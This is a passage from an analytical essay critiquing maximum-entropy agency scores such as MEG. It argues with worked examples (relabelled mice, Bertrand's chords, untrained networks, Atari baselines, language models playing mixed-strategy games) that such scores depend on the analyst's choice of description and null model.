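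The score can also depend on how often the software records a decision. The rule still holds in an environment with no chance events and the same number of options at every step, if q is the share of all action sequences that reach the goal. Suppose a robot reaches its dock only by choosing "forward" over "back" three times in a row, and manages this in 80 per cent of attempts. One sequence in eight succeeds, so the score is 1.19. If the controller logs exactly the same movements as six choices, all of which have to be "forward", one sequence in 64 succeeds and the score is 2.83.

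MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables, and that it may change if the analyst records decisions or outcomes as binary instead of fine-grained. A high score means little when it is measured on the system's own actions, such as a language model's text. If a system pursues something that nobody thought to measure, its score will be misleadingly low. They suggest avoiding the first problem by either leaving the system's actions out of the variables that the utility function can refer to or penalising complex utility functions. Neither would change the relabelled mouse's score, because its utility function is simple and refers only to the cheese.

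The score depends on how finely actions and outcomes are described. When the utility function is unknown, describing outcomes more finely can raise the score but cannot lower it, because every utility function over the coarse outcomes can still be used. Describing actions more finely can raise or lower the score.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" concludes that MEG measures the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides. This is a sensible way to read a low score, but it does not explain the effect of the gaits. If two hypotheses stay fixed, recording behaviour in more detail cannot reduce the average evidence for a true hypothesis over a false one. Adding a second "towards" label records more detail, yet it lowers the score from 0.19 to 0.04, because it changes the null hypothesis from a mouse that goes to the cheese half the time to one that goes there two-thirds of the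 time.

### Continuous actions

When an action is a continuous quantity, there are no labels to count, so the analyst has to choose a scale. Suppose a robot crosses a one-metre gap at between 1 and 2 metres per second. If its speed is uniformly distributed over this range, it exceeds 1.5 metres per second in half of all crossings. Another analyst might record the crossing time, which is between half a second and one second. If the time is uniformly distributed, the robot exceeds 1.5 metres per second in only a third of crossings, those that take less than two-thirds of a second. For a utility function that rewards speeds above 1.5 metres per second, a robot that exceeds this speed in 80 per cent of crossings scores 0.19 on the speed scale and 0.46 on the time scale.

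The nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand devised the best-known puzzle of this kind. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. How likely is this chord to be longer than the triangle's sides? Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, sets out Bertrand's answers:

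- If we fix one end of the chord and choose its direction at random, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose its distance from the centre at random, the probability is 1/2.
- If we choose its midpoint at random from the area of the circle, the probability is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall within an inner circle with a quarter of the area.

Shackel and Rowbottom (2019) show in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* that maximum entropy does not resolve the paradox. The set of chords of a circle has no natural measure, so assigning probabilities to chords requires matching them to numbers and using a measure on those numbers. Different ways of matching them can produce any probability from 0 to 1.

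MEG's definition assumes that each variable has finitely many values, so the analyst has to divide the range of a continuous action into bins. Bins of equal width in speed have unequal widths in time, so the analyst still has to choose a scale when choosing the bins.

### Why a better rule would not help

Halpern and Koller investigated whether some rule other than maximum entropy would give the same answer under every description. They considered a very broad class of rules, each of which takes a set of constraints on probabilities and selects some or all of the distributions that satisfy them. Maximum entropy usually selects one. Deduction, or entailment, keeps them all, so it reaches only conclusions that hold in every one.

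A change of description counts as legitimate here if it matches each event with an event in the new description, preserves "or" and "not", and neither adds nor removes any logical implication. For example, "colourful" may become "red or blue or green". A rule is representation independent if its conclusions are the same after every legitimate change.

Their first main result is that when the information consists only of plain facts, or there is no information at all, a representation-independent rule can do essentially nothing beyond deduction. It assigns probability 1 to any claim the facts imply and probability 0 to any claim they exclude. For any other claim, the rule can establish at most that the probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

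For example, suppose a rule gives "colourful" some probability α between 0 and 1 when we know nothing. We could have used the word "red" instead of "colourful", so "red" must also get α, and so must "blue" and "green". "Red or blue or green" must get α too, because it is another legitimate translation of "colourful". But if the three colours exclude one another, their combined probability is 3α, which equals α only if α is 0.

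Rules that do more than deduction are possible when the information includes probabilities, but nobody would want to use the example that Halpern and Koller construct. It turns "at least 1/4" into "at least 1/3" and otherwise adds nothing. They also consider a stronger requirement, robustness, under which a rule's conclusions must stay the same when someone adds a statement that links the vocabulary to another one but carries no information about the original subject. A robust rule is essentially deduction, even when the information includes probabilities.

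Maximum entropy treats two things as independent unless the available information connects them. Another of their theorems shows that no representation-independent rule can do this by default.

An agency score based on the uniform policy relies on both things that these theorems rule out. It must assign a probability to "towards" without any information about the system, and it adds up scores over 20 junctions as though a system without a goal made each choice independently. Replacing entropy with another function cannot make such a null model independent of the analyst's description, which leaves the question of whether we can justify one description over the others.

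### Symmetry, vocabulary and limited invariance

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) accepted that for continuous quantities the conclusions depend on the chosen measure. Jaynes trusted maximum entropy in discrete cases, and reported that several years of using it in physics and engineering had not produced a discrete case with an unreasonable result. The examples of the colourful object and the relabelled mouse are both discrete, so this confidence seems misplaced, at least where nothing fixes the list of possibilities.

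Jaynes proposed using symmetry to handle the continuous case, by being indifferent between equivalent problems rather than between events. Suppose two observers know nothing about the rate λ at which some event happens, and their watches run at different speeds. They face the same problem, so the same formula should describe their beliefs. This requires a probability density proportional to 1/λ. With a uniform density, exchanging watches would change the beliefs that the formula expresses.

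Bertrand's problem does not specify the size, position or orientation of the circle, so the answer should not depend on them. Jaynes used this requirement to derive a probability of 1/2. *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) adds that the resulting distribution is by far the most likely one to appear in an experiment, because producing it takes the least skill. Jaynes also threw long straws at a circle drawn on the floor, and the results agreed.

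Drory shows that the same symmetries can lead to any of Bertrand's answers, because one has to specify how the random choice happens before turning a symmetry into equations. With straws, the throw fixes a line, and moving the circle changes which point is the middle of the chord. One could instead throw darts that each carry a straw, and turn the straw until the dart is at the middle of the chord. Moving the circle then changes the chord but not its midpoint, so the same symmetry leads to different equations and a probability of 1/4. One could also spin a needle at the centre of the circle to choose a point on the edge, then spin it again at that point to choose a direction, which gives 1/3.

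Symmetry can support a null model and rule out some lists of actions. If a mouse has no interest in cheese, moving the cheese to the mouse's other side does not change how the mouse behaves. The change turns every move towards the cheese into a move away from it, so the two must be equally probable. A list that distinguishes walking from running in only one direction lacks this symmetry, so an analyst who relies on the symmetry has to reject that list.

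Many systems lack symmetry between their actions. For example, a software agent may be able to list, edit or delete files, but swapping "list" and "delete" does not produce an equivalent problem. Jaynes notes that when there are too few available transformations for the number of unknowns, they determine the probabilities only partly.

Another reply is that the choice of vocabulary carries information, so different vocabularies should lead to different answers. *What You See Is What You Get* (2014) lists the charge of language dependence as one of three common misunderstandings of maximum entropy. Halpern and Koller also have some sympathy with this reply. They compare vocabulary to the biases that every machine learning method needs to generalise from examples, and see their theorems as support for the view that a representation encodes its designer's beliefs about the world.

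But they also describe a case where this is hard to accept. Two agents have different sensors, and therefore different vocabularies, but neither has observed anything yet. If vocabulary always carried information, the agents could reasonably disagree about the distance to a tree, and each would have to change its mind if they swapped sensors.

The same test applies to agency scores. A biologist may label walking and running separately because the mouse controls them separately, and those labels reflect knowledge about the mouse. Labels that exist only because of how a programmer happened to write the tracking software do not, so if a software update changes them and the score falls from 0.19 to 0.04, the drop is not evidence about the mouse.

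Halpern and Koller favour a compromise in which an analyst decides which changes of description are reasonable and requires the same answers only under those. For example, the analyst might allow "colourful" to become "red or blue or green", but not allow "red" to become "sparrow". They consider rules that start from one or more prior distributions and change them as little as possible to fit the information. Such a rule gives the same answers after a change of description exactly when the priors for the two descriptions agree about every event that can be expressed in both.

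Maximum entropy starts from a uniform prior, so it passes this test when the change splits every possibility into the same number of new ones. The mouse's score therefore stayed the same when both directions had two gaits. An analyst who thinks gaits are irrelevant can also keep the score the same under uneven splits by giving "towards" a total probability of 1/2 and dividing that among its gaits. This amounts to using a non-uniform base measure over the labels.

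One can also keep a whole set of priors, but the conclusions are then weaker. If q may be anything from 1/3 to 2/3, the 80 per cent mouse's score is between 0.04 and 0.46. If q may be any number between 0 and 1, the score may be anything from zero upwards. Similarly, a fully representation-independent rule supports almost no conclusions about a claim that the facts leave open.

This approach can preserve some independence. Halpern and Koller start with the set of all distributions that treat the separate parts of a problem as independent. The resulting rule allows any legitimate change of description within a part, but not changes that mix parts, such as describing two successive turns by a robot as a single choice of route. The analyst could relabel the robot's turns at each junction separately and still treat the junctions as independent, although the rule would no longer give a probability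 for each turn.

### Uniform actions and uniform paths

Suppose a robot has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to one corridor, and the right door leads to a room with three corridors. If every available action is equally probable, the robot takes each door half the time. If every complete path is equally probable, it takes the right door three-quarters of the time.

Whether a robot's choice of door counts as perfectly random or somewhat purposeful depends on whether the null model is uniform over actions or over paths. A robot that tosses a coin to choose a door scores 0 for that choice if the null model is uniform over actions and 0.14 if it is uniform over paths. For a robot that takes the right door 75 per cent of the time, the scores are 0.13 and 0.

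Uniform paths have a higher total entropy over both choices (ln 4 = 1.39 nats) than uniform actions (ln 2 + ½ ln 3 = 1.24 nats), even though uniform actions maximise entropy at each choice. Taking the right door more often lowers the entropy of the first choice a little, but raises the average entropy of the second by more.

MEG's formal definition avoids the conflict by giving each decision a fixed list of options, whatever happened earlier. Every first action then has the same number of continuations, so choosing uniformly among actions makes every path equally likely. This may not hold if an analyst lists only the moves that are possible at each point, as would be natural for the doors or a board game.

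This can even make the score negative. MEG's model of goal pursuit maximises total entropy over all decisions, so if a robot's utility is the same whatever it does, the maximum entropy policy has uniform paths. The formula then subtracts the accuracy of uniform actions. A robot that tosses a coin at the doors and picks a corridor at random would score −0.14, although MEG is supposed never to fall below zero. To avoid this, the analyst can add dummy moves until every situation has the same number of options. In the example, all three moves behind the left door would lead into the same corridor. But this chooses uniform actions over uniform paths by adding labels, which is what caused the problem with the mouse.

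Burda, Duda and colleagues (2008), in *Localization of maximal entropy random walk*, worked out what happens when a walker moves around a network indefinitely. An ordinary random walker chooses each neighbouring point with equal probability. Their maximal entropy random walker makes all paths with the same length and endpoints equally probable. It moves from point i to a neighbouring point j with probability

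P(i → j) = ψⱼ / (λψᵢ)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, and ψ is the corresponding eigenvector. The adjacency matrix has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. Roughly, ψ is large at points from which many long walks are possible. When the probabilities along a path are multiplied, the intermediate values of ψ cancel, so the product depends only on the path's length and its two ends.

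For example, in a row of four rooms, an ordinary random walker in either middle room moves to the adjacent end room half the time. For this network λ is 1.62, and the maximal entropy walker makes that move only 38 per cent of the time, because an end room has only one exit. In the long run it spends 72 per cent of its time in the middle rooms, compared with 67 per cent for the ordinary walker. Its average entropy is 0.48 nats per step, and the ordinary walker's is 0.46.

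The two walkers differ much more in larger networks. Burda and colleagues took a square grid of 40 by 40 points, joined its opposite edges, and removed a small fraction of the links at random. The missing links have little effect on an ordinary walker, which visits a point with a missing link three-quarters as often as an intact one. The maximal entropy walker may stay for a while in smaller intact regions, but it eventually settles in the largest roughly circular region without defects and spends most of its time there. On a large enough grid, this happens however small the fraction of missing links is. On a regular grid with no missing links, the two walkers behave identically.

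*The various facets of random walk entropy* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2010), a later review, compares points with fewer neighbours than average to impurities that repel a particle. The walker has no preferences about where it goes, and it produces entropy at the highest rate possible on the network. But someone who saw only its movements might conclude that it liked open space and disliked damage. Xu and Rivera's classifier treated a similar pattern, a tendency to avoid staying put and to pass through many states, as a sign of goal-directedness.

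"Maximum entropy behaviour" does not pick out a single null model, even when the map and the moves are fixed. Uniform actions seem more plausible as a claim about how simple devices behave. The values of ψ depend on the whole network, so the maximal entropy walker's next step can depend on a missing link far away, and a device that reacts only to its surroundings has no information about that link. The choice is less clear if the null model is a claim about belief. An observer who sees only complete routes, and has no idea how the system chooses them, has no obvious reason to divide probability equally among the actions at each step rather than among the routes.

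### When the interface fixes the list

For some systems, the list of actions does not depend on who scores them. A board game program can submit only the moves its interface accepts, and a language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary. Everyone who scores such a system through its interface will use the same uniform policy, which is enough to make that policy a conventional baseline.

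However, engineers design interfaces for their own purposes, and a fixed list can still have duplicates. Suppose a language model has to answer a question with one of four tokens, three spellings of "yes" and one "no". The uniform policy answers yes 75 per cent of the time. A model that answers yes and no equally often would score 0.14 nats for a utility function that depends on the answer, and the sign would suggest that it was aiming for "no". Removing two of the spellings of "yes" would reduce the score to zero if the model still gave both answers equally often.

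For animals, and for most robots outside simple simulations, the analyst picks the list. No interface divides a mouse's movements into "towards" and "away", and a robot's motors receive a stream of voltages, not an instruction to turn towards the dock. Analysts also pick the list when they group an interface's actions into larger ones. Everitt and colleagues did this when they compared language models with a random choice of blocks rather than random text. The grouping suited their question, but the resulting zero depends on how they described the task as much as on the models.

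Comparing systems is safer than relying on single scores, if the systems share an interface and the analyst uses the same utility function for all of them. For a single choice between success and failure, each score is a divergence from the same baseline success rate q. If two systems both succeed more often than q, the more successful one has the higher score. Relabelling therefore changes the gap between their scores but not their order, as long as both stay above q. If either succeeds less often than q, the unsigned scores can be in the wrong order, as they were for the coin-tossing mouse.

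An analyst can sometimes use knowledge of the system to justify the choice of list. For example, if a mouse controls walking and running separately, the analyst has good reason to count them as different actions. But separate control doesn't show whether a mouse with no goal would run as often as it walked.

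## Whether systems without goals act at random

The uniform policy describes systems without goals correctly only if they spread their behaviour evenly over the available actions. No argument from maximum entropy can settle whether a mouse with no goal would run as often as it walked, because that depends on facts about mice. Some systems behave very regularly without having a goal, and others behave randomly because randomness serves a goal.

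### Untrained networks

The ball on the staircase behaved regularly without a goal. An untrained neural network is closer to the systems that researchers want to score for agency. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, come from a random number generator, so no training has pushed it towards any result.

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, tested networks with random weights on five standard control tasks. In CartPole, one of these tasks, an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and earns a point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. The researchers drew 10,000 sets of weights for each of three small network designs and gave every network 20 attempts. With the simplest design, more than 3 per cent of the networks averaged above 195 points,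 which counts as solving the task. At that rate, finding a network that solves it would take about 33 random guesses on average.

A uniform policy usually drops the pole within a few dozen steps and would practically never average 195 points over 20 attempts. As a null model, it therefore makes accidental success seem almost impossible, although about one untrained network in 30 succeeds. MEG also gives an untrained network that always reaches 200 points the same score as one trained to do so.

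Someone who accepts Dennett's intentional stance might reply that the lucky network is goal-directed regardless of where its weights came from, because supposing that it wants the pole upright helps to predict what it does. That is a reasonable defence of the score for that one network, but it doesn't justify using the uniform policy to describe untrained networks.

The other tasks were harder to solve by luck. In Pendulum, a good controller scores about −140, but the best untrained network scored −635. In a task where a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, no network of the simplest design scored above 0, but the best one with two hidden layers reached 96, above the 90 that counts as a solution. How often systems without goals succeed therefore depends on both the task and the design of the network.

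Each untrained network has its own pattern of behaviour, which tends to be simple, even though left and right may come out equally often when averaged over many networks. Heads and tails are likewise equally likely for a bent coin when nobody knows which way it bends. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees et al., 2025) measures this tendency towards simplicity in networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. Such a network could serve as the policy of a robot with seven on-off sensors and two possible moves. The sensors have 2⁷ = 128 possible combined readings, so the robot has 2¹²⁸ possible deterministic policies, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

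Most of these policies are complicated, meaning that no short description captures what they do in all 128 situations. The number of policies roughly doubles with each extra bit of description, so a uniform choice nearly always picks a complicated one. Mingard and colleagues drew random weights 100 million times for a ten-layer network. With a moderate spread of weights, the probability of each function fell with its complexity about as fast as the number of functions rose, so the network produced simple and complicated functions about equally often. The preference for simplicity was weaker with a much wider spread, but they estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as under a uniform choice.

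This is a serious problem for Xu and Rivera, whose null model is a policy drawn uniformly from all deterministic policies. Under this null, any particular policy for the seven-sensor robot has a surprise of 128 ln 2 = 89 nats. For a very simple policy, the untrained network with widely spread weights reduces this to about 31 nats. Using such networks in the null model instead of the uniform draw would lower that policy's goal-directedness ratio by a factor of 10²⁵. The uniform policy has the same weakness, because a uniformly drawn deterministic policy behaves exactly like the uniform policy the first time a robot meets each situation.

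Untrained networks also tend to give the same answer to most inputs, which is what *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) means by low entropy. A policy drawn uniformly at random goes left in more than 90 of the 128 situations only about once in a million draws. Such lopsided policies are much more common among untrained networks. *Neural Redshift* (2024) adds that a network's architecture determines how complex its untrained behaviour is, so untrained networks don't provide a single null model either.

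### Keeping a heading

A beetle crossing a field tends to continue in roughly the direction it faces, even if it isn't going anywhere in particular. Ecologists therefore often use a correlated random walk as the null model for animal movement. At each step the walker turns by a random angle, with small turns more likely than large ones and left turns as likely as right ones, so it keeps its heading for a while but has no destination.

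If each step has length 1 and c is the average cosine of the turning angle, the average squared distance from the start after n steps is

n(1 + c)/(1 − c) − 2c(1 − cⁿ)/(1 − c)²

For c = 0 this is n, the result for an ordinary random walk. Suppose a walker on a straight track repeats its last direction 90 per cent of the time and reverses 10 per cent of the time, so that c = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. After 100 steps the average squared distance is 860, so the walker is typically 29 steps away, compared with 10 for an ordinary random walker.

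Adding up the persistent walker's departure from uniform behaviour would give a score of 0.37 nats per step, or about 36 nats over the whole walk. Its MEG score depends on the utility function being tested. The walker scores 0 for a utility function that rewards reaching a particular end of the track, because its first direction is random. Although all it does is keep its heading, it scores nearly 1 nat for a utility function that rewards finishing more than 20 steps from the start. It finishes that far away about 49 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for the uniform policy.

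Untrained networks can move in much the same way. In *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, Adamczyk (2025) studied agents whose position is the input to an untrained network and whose next movement is the output. A smooth network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. If each step is short, the agent's new position resembles its old one, so it moves in almost the same direction again. Adamczyk proves that after t steps the agent's distance from a straight path is at most

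½ δ Lₐ L_π t²

Here δ is the longest possible step, L_π is the fastest rate at which the network's output changes with its input, and Lₐ is the fastest rate at which the next position changes with the action. The bound is useful only for short times because it grows with the square of t. In simulations, networks of a standard size produced nearly straight paths at first, and many missed a narrow gap in a barrier because they kept moving in the same direction. Wandering paths appeared when Adamczyk drew new weights at every step. The uniform policy is more like a network whose weights are redrawn at every step than a single untrained network.

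### Constant actions and defaults

The simplest regular behaviour is to do the same thing every time. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare et al., 2012) used it as one of the baselines for 55 Atari video games. The agent held down a single action for the whole game, and the paper reported the best result that any one action achieved. Another baseline agent picked a random action on every frame. The table gives average scores for five of the games, with the best of five learning methods for comparison.

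| Game | Random actions | Best constant action | Best learning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 21 | 19.1 |
| Centipede | 2,805 | 16,527 | 8,804 |
| Road Runner | 36 | 900 | 68 |
| Asteroids | 1,527 | 140 | 907 |
| Video Pinball | 20,021 | 705 | 16,871 |

Across all 55 games, the best constant action beat random play in 27, lost in 25 and tied in three. The comparison favours constant actions, because the researchers chose the best of up to 18 after seeing the results. Still, the results show that random play is a poor guide to what mindless behaviour can achieve.

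Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, is the clearest case. Random play scores 0, presumably because moves up and down the screen cancel out, while holding down one action scores 21. A planning program that searched simulated future play for points scored only 0.4, because the points were too far ahead for it to find. Using random play as the baseline would make the constant action seem far more purposeful than the planner.

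Bellemare and colleagues also suggest scaling scores by the range that 37 simple agents achieve. These are the random agent, the 18 constant ones, and 18 that repeat one action 95 per cent of the time and otherwise act at random. The best of the 37 scores 22.5 in Freeway, so the best learning method gets 19.1/22.5 = 0.85 on this scale. When they divided by the random agent's score, which is close to zero, the learning methods' results reached the thousands.

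Current tests of AI agents can also reward doing nothing. The benchmark τ-bench tests whether a language model can handle customer requests according to a company's rules, and marks most tasks by checking the company's database afterwards. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the database should stay unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the retail ones if it stops immediately. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) puts the retail figure at 5 of 115 tasks, or about 4 per cent.

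The choice of random policy would affect scores under the formula of Everitt and colleagues, which places a system's return on a scale from a random policy (0) to the best use of its capabilities (1). If an agent making random database changes passed no airline tasks and the best attainable rate were 76 per cent, a program that does nothing, and so passes 38 per cent, would score 0.38/0.76 = 0.5. But if the random policy chose text at random, it would hardly ever produce a valid command. It would therefore leave the database alone and pass the same tasks as the program that does nothing, so that program would score about 0.

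A system can also face a choice that none of its goals bear on. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six language models to play a game in which each of two players picks one of two letters. In one version, the prizes favoured neither letter. The models did not choose evenly. When they reasoned before answering and played the role that earns more by matching, Google's Gemma 4 picked the letter listed first in all 1,440 of its replies, and three commercial models each did so in 348 to 355 of 360. If language models behave this way when they have no reason to prefer either option, the uniform policy is a bad model of indifference.

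These models had all had training beyond predicting text. Pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text, are perhaps the best candidates for language models without goals of their own. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared versions of Llama 3.1 with and without further training. In rock-paper-scissors, the pretrained models tended to give their most likely move a probability of about 0.5, while the uniform policy gives each move 1/3. This differs from the uniform policy by at least 0.06 nats per move, or about 290 nats over the 5,000 moves that each model played. The pretrained models were still closer to random than the versions with further training, some of which became almost fully predictable in some rounds.

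### The mouse that always goes left

Defenders of MEG have a good reply to many of these cases. Regular behaviour gets a high score only if some utility function over the chosen variables predicts it, so the mouse that always goes left scores 0 for wanting cheese that is equally likely to be on either side.

This protects an analyst who has a particular goal in mind and can vary its location. The robot with the worn wheel, for example, would score 0 if someone moved its dock to a random side before each junction, because a fixed habit does not change with the goal's location.

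The protection weakens when the layout is uneven. If the cheese is on the left 80 per cent of the time, a mouse that always goes left gets it 80 per cent of the time and scores 0.19, the same as a mouse that looks for the cheese and finds it equally often. The reply also doesn't help when the task rewards regular behaviour. Points are a sensible utility function for measuring MEG in Freeway or CartPole, but an agent that holds down one action or has a lucky set of weights still earns them.

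The reply fails most clearly when the goal is unknown. If the candidate goals include being on the left, the always-left mouse scores the maximum of 0.69. The same happens with Foster's language models. Because Foster listed each action first in half of the prompts, Gemma 4 chose each action half the time overall, and a utility function over those actions would give it a score of 0. A utility function over the letter's position in the list would give it 0.69 nats per choice, or 998 nats in total.

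Perhaps the mouse does want to be on the left, because its nest is there. Turning the grid around would help to test this. A mouse that wants to reach its nest would then go right, while one with a habit of turning left would still turn left. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that changes in behaviour under interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones. But with the original layout alone, the score is 0.69 in either case. MEG uses the uniform policy as its only alternative, so the score does not reflect that "this mouse turns left" predicts the behaviour just as well without mentioning a goal.

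### Randomising on purpose

In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. If a player chooses heads with probability p and the opponent finds this out, the opponent can always choose the side that wins more often and gain |2p − 1| pennies per round on average. A player who chooses heads 80 per cent of the time would then lose an average of 0.6 pennies per round. Only p = ½ guarantees an average loss of zero, so a player who wants to avoid being exploited should behave exactly like the uniform policy.

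A player who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin scores 0 on any measure that takes the uniform policy as its null model. A worse player, who chooses heads 80 per cent of the time, departs from that policy by 0.19 nats per round. MEG cannot represent the advantage of randomising, because it holds the opponent's behaviour fixed while it compares the player's possible policies. Against a fixed opponent, some constant choice is always at least as good as tossing a coin. Randomising helps only if the opponent can learn the player's policy and respond to it.

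Other games call for randomness that is not uniform. In Foster's experiment, one player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row earns k times a base prize for Top against Left, twice the base prize for Bottom against Right, and the base prize otherwise. Column earns the base prize for Top against Left or Bottom against Right, and twice the base prize otherwise.

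In equilibrium, each player randomises so that the other gains nothing by favouring either action. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row's average prize is qk + (1 − q) for Top and q + 2(1 − q) for Bottom. These are equal when q = 1/k. The same calculation for Column's prizes shows that Row should play Top with probability ½, whatever k is. With k = 8, Row's equilibrium policy is uniform, while Column's is 0.32 nats away from uniform. Both are playing equally well, and their distances from the uniform policy differ only because of the prizes.

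The language models mostly failed to play this way. With k = 8, all six chose Top in at least 95 per cent of their replies as Row when they reasoned first, much as human players had in an earlier experiment. In every sampled reply, Gemma 4 worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. When Foster removed the opponent and told the models to choose with unequal probabilities, they still nearly always picked the option they were meant to choose more often if they had reasoned first.

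Foster also gave the models a tool that returned random numbers. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in nearly every decision, and its choices came within about 2 percentage points of the equilibrium probabilities on average. An opponent who had studied its earlier choices could no longer gain a clear advantage. Gemma 4 used the tool in only 7 per cent of decisions with k = 4 or 8, and remained exploitable. As Row, Claude Haiku 5.5 moved towards the uniform policy by playing better, so a score based only on its final choices would fall. Recording the tool calls as well would provide evidence that the randomness was deliberate.

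West and Potts found a similar mismatch between predictability and success. They matched each model against an opponent that knew its move probabilities and chose the best reply to its most likely move. The larger pretrained Llama model lost 49 per cent of its rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 34 per cent. Meta's further-trained version departed more from uniform play and lost 67 per cent and won 17 per cent.

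### Keeping options open

Some agents look purposeful because they maximise an entropy. Suppose a robot stands on the first of three squares in a row, with a pit on its left and a wall beyond the third square. At each step it moves left or right, and moving into the wall leaves it where it is. If it falls into the pit, it can only stay there.

There are 245 possible paths over ten steps, and only one begins with a fall, because the path cannot vary after a fall. A robot that maximises the entropy of its whole path makes all 245 equally probable, so it steps into the pit on its first move with probability 1/245, or 0.4 per cent, compared with one half under the uniform policy. After ten steps, it is still out of the pit 80 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent under the uniform policy. Its MEG score is 0.87 nats for a utility function that rewards staying out of the pit.

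The robot chooses each move with a probability proportional to the number N of paths that remain possible afterwards. Since N = exp(ln N), this is the same as a Boltzmann policy with β = 1 and a utility of ln N. The robot therefore behaves exactly like an agent that imperfectly pursues a large number of possible futures. It looks purposeful because it tends to avoid dead ends, which have few futures, and avoiding them requires taking account of consequences several steps ahead. The choice matters less farther from the pit. From the middle square with ten steps left, the robot moves away from the pit 69 per cent of the time.

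Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer developed a physical version of this idea in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013). They proposed a force

F = T ∇S

where S is the entropy of the paths a system could follow over some period, ∇S is the direction in which that entropy increases fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. In their simulations, a particle in a box moved to the centre, where walls restrict its future least. A cart with a hanging pole swung the pole up and kept it upright, since from there the pole can reach other positions more easily. Nobody had told the cart that upright was good.

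*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes agents whose only reward is the entropy of their own future actions and states, with less weight on the distant future. One simulated creature lives in a set of rooms and dies if it runs out of energy. It wanders widely but goes to find food when its energy is low, because a dead creature has no further actions to vary. An observer would probably conclude that it wants to eat, although food is only a means for it to keep moving.

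These agents seem to have a goal, high path entropy, rather than merely looking purposeful, since they need some model of their surroundings to compare possible futures and they act on the comparison. If so, maximising entropy is compatible with pursuing a goal. An analyst who used uniform paths as the null model would give the robot beside the pit a score of 0, however reliably it stayed out.

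## Why maximum entropy conflicts with conditionalization

An observer who knows nothing about a system might reasonably give each of its possible actions the same probability, even if real systems without goals rarely behave that way. When the observer learns something new, conditionalization revises the old probabilities, while maximum entropy recalculates them from everything now known. In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony showed that these rules can conflict. An observer who starts from a uniform distribution and then learns an average can follow both rules only if they were already certain what the average would be.

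The rules often agree, as they do when someone learns that a fair die shows an even number. The philosopher Jon Williamson restates a known theorem about such cases in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism* (2009). The rules agree if four conditions hold:

- The information is an event in the outcome space.
- Its only effect is to make that event certain.
- It is consistent with what one already knows.
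- The conditionalized distribution still satisfies all the earlier constraints.

"This die's average throw is 4.5" fails the first condition, because it is neither one of the six outcomes nor a set of them.

### A die with three faces

Suppose a die has faces 1, 2 and 3, and we know nothing else about it. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/3. If we then learn that the mean throw is m, the distribution takes the exponential form, with each probability proportional to exp(−β × face). Dividing through by the term for face 2 gives

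P(2) = 1 / (e^β + 1 + e^−β)

The sum of e^β and e^−β is at least 2, and equals 2 only when β = 0. P(2) is therefore at most 1/3, and it reaches 1/3 only when the mean is 2. In terms of the mean,

P(2) = (√(4 − 3(m − 2)²) − 1) / 3

| Mean | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 |
| 2.0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2.2 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.438 |
| 2.5 | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |
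| 2.8 | 0.026 | 0.147 | 0.826 |

Now suppose we could learn the mean by conditionalizing. Each possible mean then has a prior probability, and our present probability for face 2 must equal the average of the probabilities we would have after learning each mean, weighted by those priors. The present probability is 1/3 and none of the later ones is higher, so the average can equal 1/3 only if we are already certain that the mean is 2.

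For example, if we thought that means of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 were equally likely, the average maximum entropy probability of face 2 would be 0.29. Someone who conditionalizes and expects to adopt the maximum entropy distribution for whichever mean they learn would therefore have to start with a probability of 0.29 for face 2, not 1/3.

Friedman and Shimony were writing about physics, where the faces are energy levels. Friedman (1973) notes in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* that the required certainty there amounts to being sure that the system's surroundings have an infinite temperature. The original proof needed one value to equal the average of all of them, as face 2 does here. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, extended it to any three or more different values. For any β other than zero, the exponential curve is strictly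 convex, and so is an average of such curves. A strictly convex curve cannot have the same height at three points, but a uniform prior requires the same height at every face. Someone with an ordinary die would therefore have to be certain that its mean is 3.5. With only two outcomes there is no conflict, because the mean alone determines both probabilities.

The conflict remains when the information is vaguer. Friedman points out that no finite amount of evidence fixes a mean exactly, so perhaps we could learn only that it lies between two limits. If the limits are 2.4 and 2.6, the permitted distribution with the highest entropy has a mean of 2.4, and P(2) falls to 0.29. If the limits include 2, P(2) stays at 1/3. P(2) still cannot rise, so the two rules agree only if we are certain that the limits will include 2.

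### Judy Benjamin

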